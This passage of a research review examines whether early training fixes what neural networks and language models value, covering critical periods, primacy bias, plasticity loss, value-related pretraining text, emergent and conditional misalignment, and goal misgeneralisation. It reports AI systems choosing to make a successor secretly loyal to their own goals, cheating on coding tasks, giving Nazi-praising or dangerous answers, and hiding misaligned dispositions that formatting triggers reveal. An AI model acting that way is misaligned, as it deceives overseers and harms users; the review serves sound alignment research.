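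Networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they were much less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as the network trained only on sharp pictures. Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did most harm when it began at around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late. They conclude that no amount of further training can undo the damage, though the main experiment tested only 160 epochs.

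Other kinds of poor input had different effects:

- When the early pictures were upside down, the network soon recovered.
- When the early labels were shuffled, so that a ship might count as a dog, it also recovered.
- When random noise replaced the early pictures, some damage remained, but less than after blurring.

The shuffled labels are the closest of these to a false early lesson. The network first learned wrong answers, but this had no lasting effect once it was trained on the right ones. Blurring did a different kind of damage, leaving the network poor at using fine detail. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise did less harm than blurring because the network learned nothing about pictures from noise, whereas it learned from blurred pictures that pictures contain no fine detail.

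They also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose sharply early in training and then fell, and the harm from a brief blur followed the same curve. In networks that trained on blurred pictures, the output came to depend mostly on the last layer. If the blur ended early, much of this dependence shifted to the middle layers, as in a normal network, but if it ended late, the balance between the layers hardly changed.

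### Why depth matters

Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes in the ageing brain, which a computer program does not have. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) looked for the simplest network that would show critical periods. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a stack of layers can compute only what a single layer could. Depth still changes how the network learns, because the update to each layer depends on the strength of the others.

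Imagine two pathways that both contribute to the same output, like two eyes looking at the same scene. If all the layers in a pathway start out equally weak, its strength grows at a speed proportional to

strength^(2 − 2/D) × remaining error,

where D is the number of layers. With one layer the exponent is zero, so a weak pathway learns as fast as a strong one. With two layers the exponent is 1, and a pathway that is ten times as strong learns ten times as fast. With three layers it learns about 22 times as fast.

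Suppose the strengths of the two pathways must add up to 10, and both start at 0.01. We block pathway B until pathway A has reached 2, and then let both learn. The formula gives these final strengths:

| Layers | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

In the deeper networks, pathway A removes nearly all the error before pathway B can grow. If we blocked B only after both had reached 5, nothing would change, because there would be no error left to learn from. In simulations by Kleinman and colleagues, early blocks likewise had large effects, late blocks had almost none, and the difference increased with depth.

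The early block changed which pathway the network relied on, but not its final output. To see whether early training could cause lasting mistakes, the researchers gave networks a different task, filling the gaps in a 100-by-100 table. The numbers in each table came from a few underlying patterns, much as people's film ratings might come from a few basic tastes. The networks trained first on a table with ten patterns and then on one with five.

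When a three-layer network was given only 2,000 of the second table's 10,000 entries, long training on the first table made it worse at predicting the missing ones. It fit the entries it was given but did not find the simpler structure behind them. When it was given 4,000 entries, it learned the second table correctly no matter how long it had trained on the first. As with the unused weight in the tiny network, the early solution persisted only where the later data were too sparse to rule it out.

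The order of the tasks mattered too. Starting with a table no more complex than the second one did no harm. One-layer networks showed no effect of early training, but only because they could not predict missing entries with or without it.

### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

Researchers chose the data for the image networks, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own, so a bad start can also affect what it sees later. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines "primacy bias" as a tendency to fit early experiences too closely, in a way that damages later learning.

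Many agents store their interactions and learn from them repeatedly, a method known as experience replay. This makes them learn from early interactions more often than later ones. If an agent draws evenly from everything it has stored, then over 100,000 steps it will use an interaction from step 1,000 between six and seven times as often as one from step 50,000. The older interaction has been available for longer, and at first the agent had fewer others to draw from.

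Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They updated the agent 100,000 times on its first 100 interactions alone, then returned to normal training, with one update per new interaction. After almost a million new interactions, the agent had still not recovered.

Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, but a milder version, with nine updates per interaction from the start, also performed poorly on the same task. To check whether the agent's poor behaviour had produced data that were useless for learning, the researchers gave all its stored data to a new agent with the same design and random starting weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the problem was the old network's inability to learn from the data.

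To fix this, they replaced some of the network's layers with random new weights at regular intervals and kept the stored data. They tested this on three learning algorithms (SPR, SAC and DrQ). The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores. The Atari and robot scores are on different scales.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
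| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets range from 26 to 34 per cent. SAC's gain is the least certain, because its 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without resets overlap. Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily, and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per interaction. They made little difference in some tasks where the agent already did well without them.

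After a reset, an agent usually regained its old performance within a few thousand steps by relearning from the stored data. Performance was much worse when the researchers also deleted that data. For SPR and SAC, the stored data included the agent's first interactions, so the early experiences themselves did not harm a network with fresh weights.

However, a reset both erases what the old layers had learned and provides new weights that are easy to train. If the agent then improves, we can't tell whether an early lesson or a poor ability to learn had held it back.

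### From early overfitting to lost plasticity

Later researchers have mostly favoured the second explanation. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, report a move away from early overfitting and towards changes in the network that researchers can measure. Their definition compares a used network with a new one:

plasticity loss = error of the used network on a new task − error of a fresh network on that task,

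where both have had the same training on the new task. Three changes often accompany it:

- **Inactive units.** A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If the total is negative for every input, small changes to the weights make no difference to the output, so training has nothing to work with.
- **Growing weights.** Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so that only the direction of a unit's weights matters and not their size. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a set of weights of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but a set of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. Larger weights therefore have much the same effect as a lower learning rate.
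- **Collapsing features.** Features are the network's internal description of a situation. If different situations come to have nearly the same description, the last layer can hardly give them different values.

These changes can develop when a network has to keep adjusting to changing targets. Reinforcement learning agents have to do this because they learn partly from their own estimates, which keep changing. None of these changes to the network is a record of a particular early event.

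Two findings in the survey support this reading. First, plasticity loss also appears in Atari games such as Phoenix when the agent reuses its data at an ordinary rate, so heavy repetition of early data worsens the problem but isn't necessary for it. Second, Hussing and colleagues gave agents the same kind of heavy priming as the running robot but kept the length of their feature vectors fixed, and these agents could match unprimed ones. Fixed-length features stop value estimates from growing out of control, so runaway estimates probably caused much of the damage that Nikishin and colleagues found.

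Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, still take the older view, describing primacy bias as overfitting to early experience. They selectively alter weights during training to keep early experiences from dominating, and report better results on simulated robots. They also found that adding noise to the network can help, which fits either account.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, take a position between the two. They argue that networks often fail to overwrite the features they learned early, and that these features then hinder later tasks. They compare the problem with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In both cases, they suggest, the network has to form new features, and raising its effective learning rate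 helps. They report that this worked in several settings, including reinforcement learning.

On this account, some of what a network learns early survives as features, but features only describe a situation. A network could keep its old description of a lever and still learn that pulling it has become a good idea.

### Long training in language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from huge amounts of text. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting those that encode the vocabulary. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which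 was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to get worse after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh, because for a while its practice with other languages helped. From these results the researchers estimated when the decline begins:

number of 5-billion-token blocks = 0.000013 × parameters^0.83.

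Doubling a model's size therefore increases the number of tokens before the decline by a bit less than 80 per cent. For a model with a billion parameters, the rule predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to a model three times the size of the largest one tested.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. This is good evidence that plasticity loss can occur without any lasting attachment to early content, because the early data in a constant mixture have the same mix of languages as the later data. The declines were fairly small, and these models could still learn Vietnamese, only less efficiently than before.

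The internal signs of plasticity loss did not explain the results well. In a model with 12 million parameters, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle without any rise in inactive units. In a model with 106 million, learning declined while the average size of the weights was falling. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that no single measure accounts for the loss.

Long first training can also make a model's old skills fragile, which makes later training less effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its first training on text. Before post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and to prefer some answers, the version that had read 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had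 read 2.3 trillion. After both went through post-training, it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on a standard reasoning test, roughly the level of a version that had read only 1.5 trillion.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its ability to predict ordinary text. Further training with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer early training had made old skills easier to lose, which is almost the opposite of holding on to what was learned first. They did not find the problem in 7-billion-parameter models initially trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may depend on size or begin later in larger models.

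Some kinds of later training hardly disturb what a model learned first. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's features barely changed when it was trained with rewards for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Features changed much more in models trained to imitate example answers. The published models they compared also differed in their training data, so the training method may not be the only cause.

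Nguyen and colleagues call this reliance on old features a primacy bias, and they find that it makes hard problems slow to learn. In their own experiment, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty. They then counted how many problems from an Olympiad test it could solve at least once in 128 attempts:

- The original model solved 68.8 per cent.
- After training on hard problems it solved 69.9 per cent.
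- After training on easy problems it solved 66.4 per cent.

These differences are small. The features had barely moved at first, but the model still lost some of its original skills with longer training. When the researchers extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that had been beyond the original model, but it forgot easier ones, and its overall results fell. The study measured skill at mathematics, so we can't infer from it how lasting a model's values are.

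### Unable to learn, or keeping an old value?

Suppose two agents learned early in training that pulling a lever is worth −0.5. Pulling it is now worth 0.3, but both still avoid it. The first has lost so much plasticity that it cannot learn anything new. The second quickly learns what a new button does but still values the lever at −0.5. Only the second agent is holding on to this valuation in particular, but we cannot tell the two apart by testing the lever alone.

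Teaching both agents something unrelated would separate them, as the Vietnamese test does for language models. Klein and colleagues describe another useful test, called plasticity injection, which gives a network new weights without changing what it currently predicts:

value estimate = old network + new network − frozen copy of the new network.

Only the new network can change. At first, its outputs and its copy's cancel out, so the agent's value estimates are exactly the same as before. If the agent then improves, a lack of plasticity was limiting its learning. The improvement cannot come from erasing the old estimates, as it could with a reset, because this method keeps them.

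The closest case to a retained early valuation is an agent that stopped exploring. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents to reach a goal across a small island laid out as a grid. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt. After its early penalties, the ordinary agent gave every square a low value, even the safe ones. It then rarely reached the goal, and instead moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

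When the researchers gave another agent each square's distance from the water, it assigned low values to the squares beside the water and higher values to safer ones. Because it had this information, the early penalties didn't lower the value of the whole island, and the agent kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

Mani and colleagues attribute the ordinary agent's caution to primacy bias, but avoidance can explain much of it, since the agent had stopped trying the actions that might have shown its estimates were too low. The researchers did not test whether the agent could still have learned from better evidence.

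The table sorts the experiments by what lasted and by whether the network could still learn.

| Experiment | What lasted | Could the network still learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Nothing noticeable | Yes |
| Blurred pictures | Poor use of fine detail | Yes, but it did not fully recover |
| Table with few visible entries | Part of an early solution | Yes, with more data |
| Heavy priming of the running robot | Poor performance | Hardly at all |
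| Eight languages in turn | Slower learning of Vietnamese | Yes, but less efficiently |
| Penalties on the island | Low values for every square | Not tested |

None of these experiments shows an agent that can still learn but keeps an early valuation despite plenty of evidence against it. Researchers could test for this by training the island agent on recordings of successful crossings while also teaching it an unrelated task. If it learned the new task but still gave low values to the safe squares, neither avoidance nor a general loss of plasticity could explain those low values.

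## Do the early stages of training fix what a language model values?

Early training can influence the values a language model expresses after later training, but it doesn't fix them. Later examples often change those values quickly. When earlier values survive, it is usually unclear whether this is because they came first or because the early stages contained far more data. In the best test so far, researchers gave models the same value-related text at different points in training. Including it from the start helped on some measures but not on others.

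### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in four stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Many developers end this stage with midtraining, a shorter phase on selected text.
2. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests.
3. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely.
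4. In reinforcement learning on tasks, it earns rewards for good results, such as correct solutions in mathematics.

The last three stages make up post-training. "Early" can therefore mean the start of pretraining, the whole of pretraining or the first stage of post-training.

### How researchers measure a model's values

In this research, a model's values are tendencies in what it writes or does, unlike those of Barberis and Jin's simulated investors, which are stored estimates of reward. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured these tendencies with 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The model answered each question five times. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

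*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,174 two-option dilemmas, written with the help of an AI model. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between giving it the goals the developers specified and making it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend.

Answers to such questions are weaker evidence of a model's values than its behaviour is. A model may pick the honest option on a test and still cheat during a long task where cheating would help. Its answers can also depend on small details of the question, so a model that passes a standard test may fail a reworded one.

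### Instruction tuning and preference training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions of four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) during post-training. They compared two sets of instruction examples: WildChat, which contains real conversations with an AI model, and Alpaca, which a model generated.

Instruction tuning quickly changed the opinions the models expressed. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability came close to its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly increased neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts were in the same direction as the training data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72 per cent of the WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent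 of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. Instruction tuning comes early in post-training but after all of pretraining, so the rapid change it produces is evidence that pretraining had not fixed those values.

The researchers describe the later changes from training on two widely used preference datasets as minimal, though some were fairly large. One training method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points, and another raised it by 20. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style rather than opinion, so they provide little training signal for changing a model's views.

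To test this explanation, the researchers made answer pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. They then trained the smallest Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, using three common methods. The changes in its support for immigration were:

- 53 points with direct preference optimisation (DPO)
- 15 points with simple preference optimisation (SimPO)
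- no change with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

When the researchers reversed the preferences, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration.

PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model, and opinions changed more when the researchers weakened it. The PPO result therefore doesn't show that early opinions are inherently hard to change. DPO also uses the instruction-tuned model as a reference point, so developers partly build this persistence into the training method.

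Instruction tuning also seems important in much larger models. In an informal update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only instruction tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on dilemmas, harmful requests and a behavioural test, which measured how often a model cheated when told to make a program faster.

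The Google DeepMind team limits its claim to Gemini, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. It also shows only that the later stages Google used made little difference; other training might make more. In a follow-up, the team reports that removing instruction examples with an unwanted property often fails to remove that property from the model. A trait may therefore come from something other than the examples that most obviously display it.

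### Text about AI in pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave like the AI systems described in their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text, varying only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most of this material. For two others, they added synthetic stories, articles and lectures about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's texts and well in the other's. The added material made up about 1 per cent of the text.

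The extra texts described situations from some of the test questions, with thousands of documents for each. The researchers kept back 1,503 other questions to check whether the effect extended beyond those situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions covered by the extra texts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
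| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra texts about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the ordinary amount. Some effect of pretraining therefore remained after post-training.

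But post-training did little to counter that influence. Tice and colleagues point out that its safety examples were mostly about users who wanted to misuse the model, while the test questions were about the AI itself being deceptive or seeking power.

After post-training, the model trained on extra texts about misaligned AI chose misaligned options less often than the model trained on the ordinary amount, so the early bad examples did not leave a lasting bad disposition. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it.

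The good examples also worked when they came only late in training. The post-trained model that had these examples throughout pretraining and midtraining chose the misaligned option 13.2 per cent of the time. A model trained on them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were these synthetic examples, chose it 15.2 per cent of the time, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The researchers trained each version only once, so the 2-point difference may be due to chance.

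### The same text throughout or only at the end

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late exposure to the same amount of value-related text. They used another AI model to write short reflections on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content against a written set of principles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text.

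The researchers trained one version of their model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only during midtraining. Both versions were trained on the same tokens overall, then given the same instruction tuning on 300,000 conversations. The researchers ran this comparison with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

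Reading the reflections from the start had a clear advantage on values:

- The model followed the written principles better.
- It chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that training had not covered. The advantage over the late version was about 4 percentage points at the smaller size and 19 points at the larger.
- Its choices gave most priority to truthfulness and justice. The late version gave most priority to learning and creativity, as did models that had read no reflections.

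The late version was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Minder and colleagues suggest recency may explain this. The early version's advantage on values shrank when the instruction examples did not express the same character as the reflections, so early reading alone did not determine how the model behaved.

This is the best evidence that timing can affect a model's values, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early text. The model that trained on reflections early also continued to train on them later, so it may have done better because the reflections were spread across many subjects and stages, not because the first ones had more influence. The learning rate also falls during midtraining, which could have weakened the effect of the late reflections.

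Differences in method may explain why late text worked so much better for Tice and colleagues. They raised the learning rate again for midtraining, and many of their texts described the same situations as the test questions. Minder and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas much further from the training text.

Introducing safety material earlier in training isn't always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or not at all. The material included refusals of harmful requests, explanations of why some content is dangerous, and labels on harmful text. Before introducing it, they trained the models only on ordinary text that was safe.

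With the usual way of generating answers, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest before post-training. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. But with a search method that drops answers the model is likely to mark as harmful, starting from the beginning was best.

Models that started training on safety material earlier also trained on more of it, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. But more material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. The tests measured responses to harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about a model's other values.

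### Returning to earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to slip back towards what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They saved three copies of a model at successive points in instruction tuning, then trained the copies on each other's answers. In all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers produced a lower training error than the reverse. The gap ranged from almost nothing to about 0.1, on errors of 0.15 to 0.32. This is indirect evidence, because the two directions used different answers and some answers are easier to predict.

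In a second experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad examples. The models that had seen more good examples got worse faster and ended up worse than those that had seen fewer.

The faster decline is unsurprising, because a model that has moved further from the bad examples makes larger prediction errors on them, so each example changes the model more. This doesn't explain why the same models ended up worse. But the bad examples themselves pushed the models in that direction, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate a return to pretraining from ordinary learning of new data.

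The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The researchers explain it with a rule about how further training affects what a model has learned from each dataset:

change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset.

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, a little further training damages the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues' explanation depends on the quantity of data rather than the order of training, so it would apply just as well if the larger dataset came last.

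*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models taught to reflect on safety only in post-training with models taught to do so in both pretraining and post-training. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in the first group, but the habit lasted better in the second. The second group had more safety training as well as an earlier start, so this study also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

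Pretraining also leaves traces inside the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can strengthen a pattern to make a model display the trait. Patterns found early in pretraining still worked after post-training, and preference training mainly reduced how strongly the model showed the traits. A model can therefore keep the ability to portray a character without usually behaving like it.

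### Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

A small amount of later training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

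More training alone does not explain the effect, because harmless versions of the same data do not have a comparable one, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect usually appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it.

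*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rates of misalignment fell sharply when researchers changed the format of the training data but kept the content.

Good values from pretraining do not necessarily protect a model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their extra texts about well-behaved AI did not prevent it.

*Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examines whether later training erases a disposition or only hides it. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions. But even after all 10,000 examples, misaligned answers returned when a prompt asked for the answer formatted like Python code, so the later training had only hidden the earlier disposition.

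Mixing the two kinds of example had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the prompt included the coding format. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were under 2.1 per cent and 31.2 per cent.

Good behaviour learned earlier can survive bad training in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall. When a question mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The model had learned to behave differently in different contexts, so neither disposition had simply replaced the other.

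### Timing or quantity?

A stage can have more influence because it contains more data. Suppose a model is trained on 990 texts that express one opinion and ten that express another, and its final opinion is a weighted average of the opinions in the texts. The table shows how much weight the ten texts receive under three learning rules.

| Learning rule | Ten texts come last | Ten texts come first |
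|---|---|---|
| Every text counts equally | 1% | 1% |
| Recency (learning rate of 0.1 throughout) | 65% | Almost 0% |
| Primacy (learning rate of 1 ÷ t² at text t) | Almost 0% | 91% |

If the ten texts come last and have little effect, the model may have a primacy bias, or it may be weighting every text equally. Putting the ten texts first would distinguish between these explanations. Most research on values resembles only the arrangement in which the small set comes last. For example, Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens in pretraining and midtraining combined, then on about 4 billion in instruction tuning.

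Pretraining also teaches a model to continue text by many authors, while instruction tuning teaches it to answer as one assistant. The stages use different learning rates too, so a token may have more or less influence for reasons other than how early the model saw it.

Even studies designed to test the order of training data can change how much of each kind a model reads. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The models spent the first half of training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. Those that didn't start with English were worse at predicting it at the end, but they had also read much less English in total, so the comparison does not isolate timing. The study also measures skill at predicting text rather than values, and a lasting weakness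 in that skill could come from plasticity loss.

A few studies keep the data the same and change only the order:

- *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same examples, in a different order, used words with detectably different frequencies.
- For *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers arranged the same pretraining text in four ways. The models went through the same phases of learning each time. The order affected how stable training was in small models, but mattered less in larger ones.
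- *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports clearly different models after researchers swapped the last two stages of post-training. They trained only one model in each order, so the difference may have another cause.

These studies provide evidence that the order of training data can have a lasting effect on a model, but none measures whether it changes the model's values. Minder and colleagues did measure values, and they held the value-related tokens fixed. Their results suggest that starting early improves moral choices and that late training improves resistance to jailbreaks. The results do not show that the earliest text has the most influence, because no version of the model was trained on the reflections only at the beginning.

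Ji and colleagues' rule implies that the return towards pretraining behaviour they describe is evidence about the quantity of training data, not its order. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining had a lasting influence, but this does not show that earlier text has more effect, since a much smaller amount of text worked almost as well at the end. On present evidence, what a model reads early can affect its later values, but nobody has shown that it has more effect than an equal amount of similar text read late, at the same learning rate.

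## Can something valued early as a means stay valued after it stops being useful?

It can, as long as the agent gets no evidence against the old value. In experiments, artificial agents keep goals they learned in a first stage of training through a second stage that leaves those goals out. But these experiments do not show that a value lasts longer because the agent learned it early, or that a means can turn into an end.

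### Three readings of persistence

The hypothesis has three steps:

1. Early in training, an agent learns that some thing X leads to reward.
2. It stores a high value for X.
3. Later, X no longer leads to reward, but the agent still pursues it.

Suppose X is a key that opens a chest with a reward inside. Someone changes the locks, so the key opens nothing, but the agent goes on collecting keys. There are three possible explanations:

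- **Outdated belief.** The agent still expects keys to open chests. It would stop if it knew about the new locks.
- **Outdated cached value.** The agent has stored a high value for picking up keys, and acts on it without working out what a key would do now.
- **Pursuit as an end.** The agent wants keys for their own sake, even if it knows that they open nothing.

The agent's final goal has changed only in the third case. An experimenter could try to tell the three cases apart with tests in which the agent first sees keys fail to open chests, then discovers a lever that drops new keys, and finally is penalized for each key it picks up.

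| Test | Outdated belief | Outdated cached value | Pursuit as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent watches keys fail | Stops collecting keys | Carries on | Carries on |
| It finds a new way to get keys | Ignores it | Probably ignores it | Uses it |
| Each key has a cost | Has already stopped | Stops gradually | Accepts the cost |

The last two tests are less decisive than they look. An agent might have cached a value for holding a key as well as for picking one up, and it would then use the lever too. Training can also change what an agent wants, so an agent that values keys as an end might stop valuing them after repeated penalties, just as a cached value would fade. The best evidence that an agent values keys as an end would be that it correctly predicts that keys open nothing and still finds new ways to get them while its learning is switched off.

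A means can also become an end because the training itself rewards the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may eat them only for her health. An assistant that learns its goals from her choices could wrongly conclude that she values vegetables for their own sake. The paper describes a simple environment in which this kind of mistake leads to very bad outcomes. The training in this case would have rewarded the wrong goal all along, so the assistant's values would not be left over from an earlier stage.

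### Unlearning the value of a key

Suppose that picking up a key is worth 1.0 while keys open chests, and that the agent has learned this value exactly. Keys then stop opening anything, and each one costs 0.1 to pick up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first useless key produces a prediction error of −1.1 and lowers the stored value to 0.89. After n useless keys,

value = −0.1 + 1.1 × 0.9^n.

The value is 0.28 after ten pickups and 0.03 after twenty. It turns negative at the 23rd, and an agent that can walk past keys without a penalty then stops collecting them. By then its penalties total 2.3, slightly more than the reward from two chests.

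The outcome depends on what the later training contains:

| Later training | Useless keys picked up | Value of a key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mazes without keys | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 mazes where keys still open chests | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mazes with useless keys that cost nothing | 23 | 0.09 |
| Mazes with useless keys that cost 0.1 | 23 | −0.003 |

In the first two cases there is no prediction error for keys, so another million mazes of the same kind would leave the value at 1.0. When useless keys are free, the value shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so an agent with no better option might keep collecting them. More data will not correct an old value unless some of those data show that keys have become useless or costly.

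The number of pickups also depends on how fast the agent learns. At a learning rate of 0.01, it must pick up 239 useless keys before the value turns negative. If it instead averages all its past outcomes and has already picked up 50 useful keys, it must pick up 501 useless ones.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes of this kind, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

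In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of its time trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests shut. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it found keys more often than it earned rewards. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

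The agent behaved as if it valued keys for their own sake, but the experiment is weak evidence that such a value lasts after it stops being useful. The agent had no further training in the test mazes, so it had no chance to unlearn anything, and half the keys there were still useful. In training, collecting every key had also been equivalent to collecting only the keys it needed, so the agent had never had a reason to distinguish the two.

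Another experiment in the study shows how hard it can be to identify what an agent values. In a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how good each situation was. The estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Its actions did not follow its estimates, so a test of whether a value persists should measure both.

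### How much contrary evidence does an agent need?

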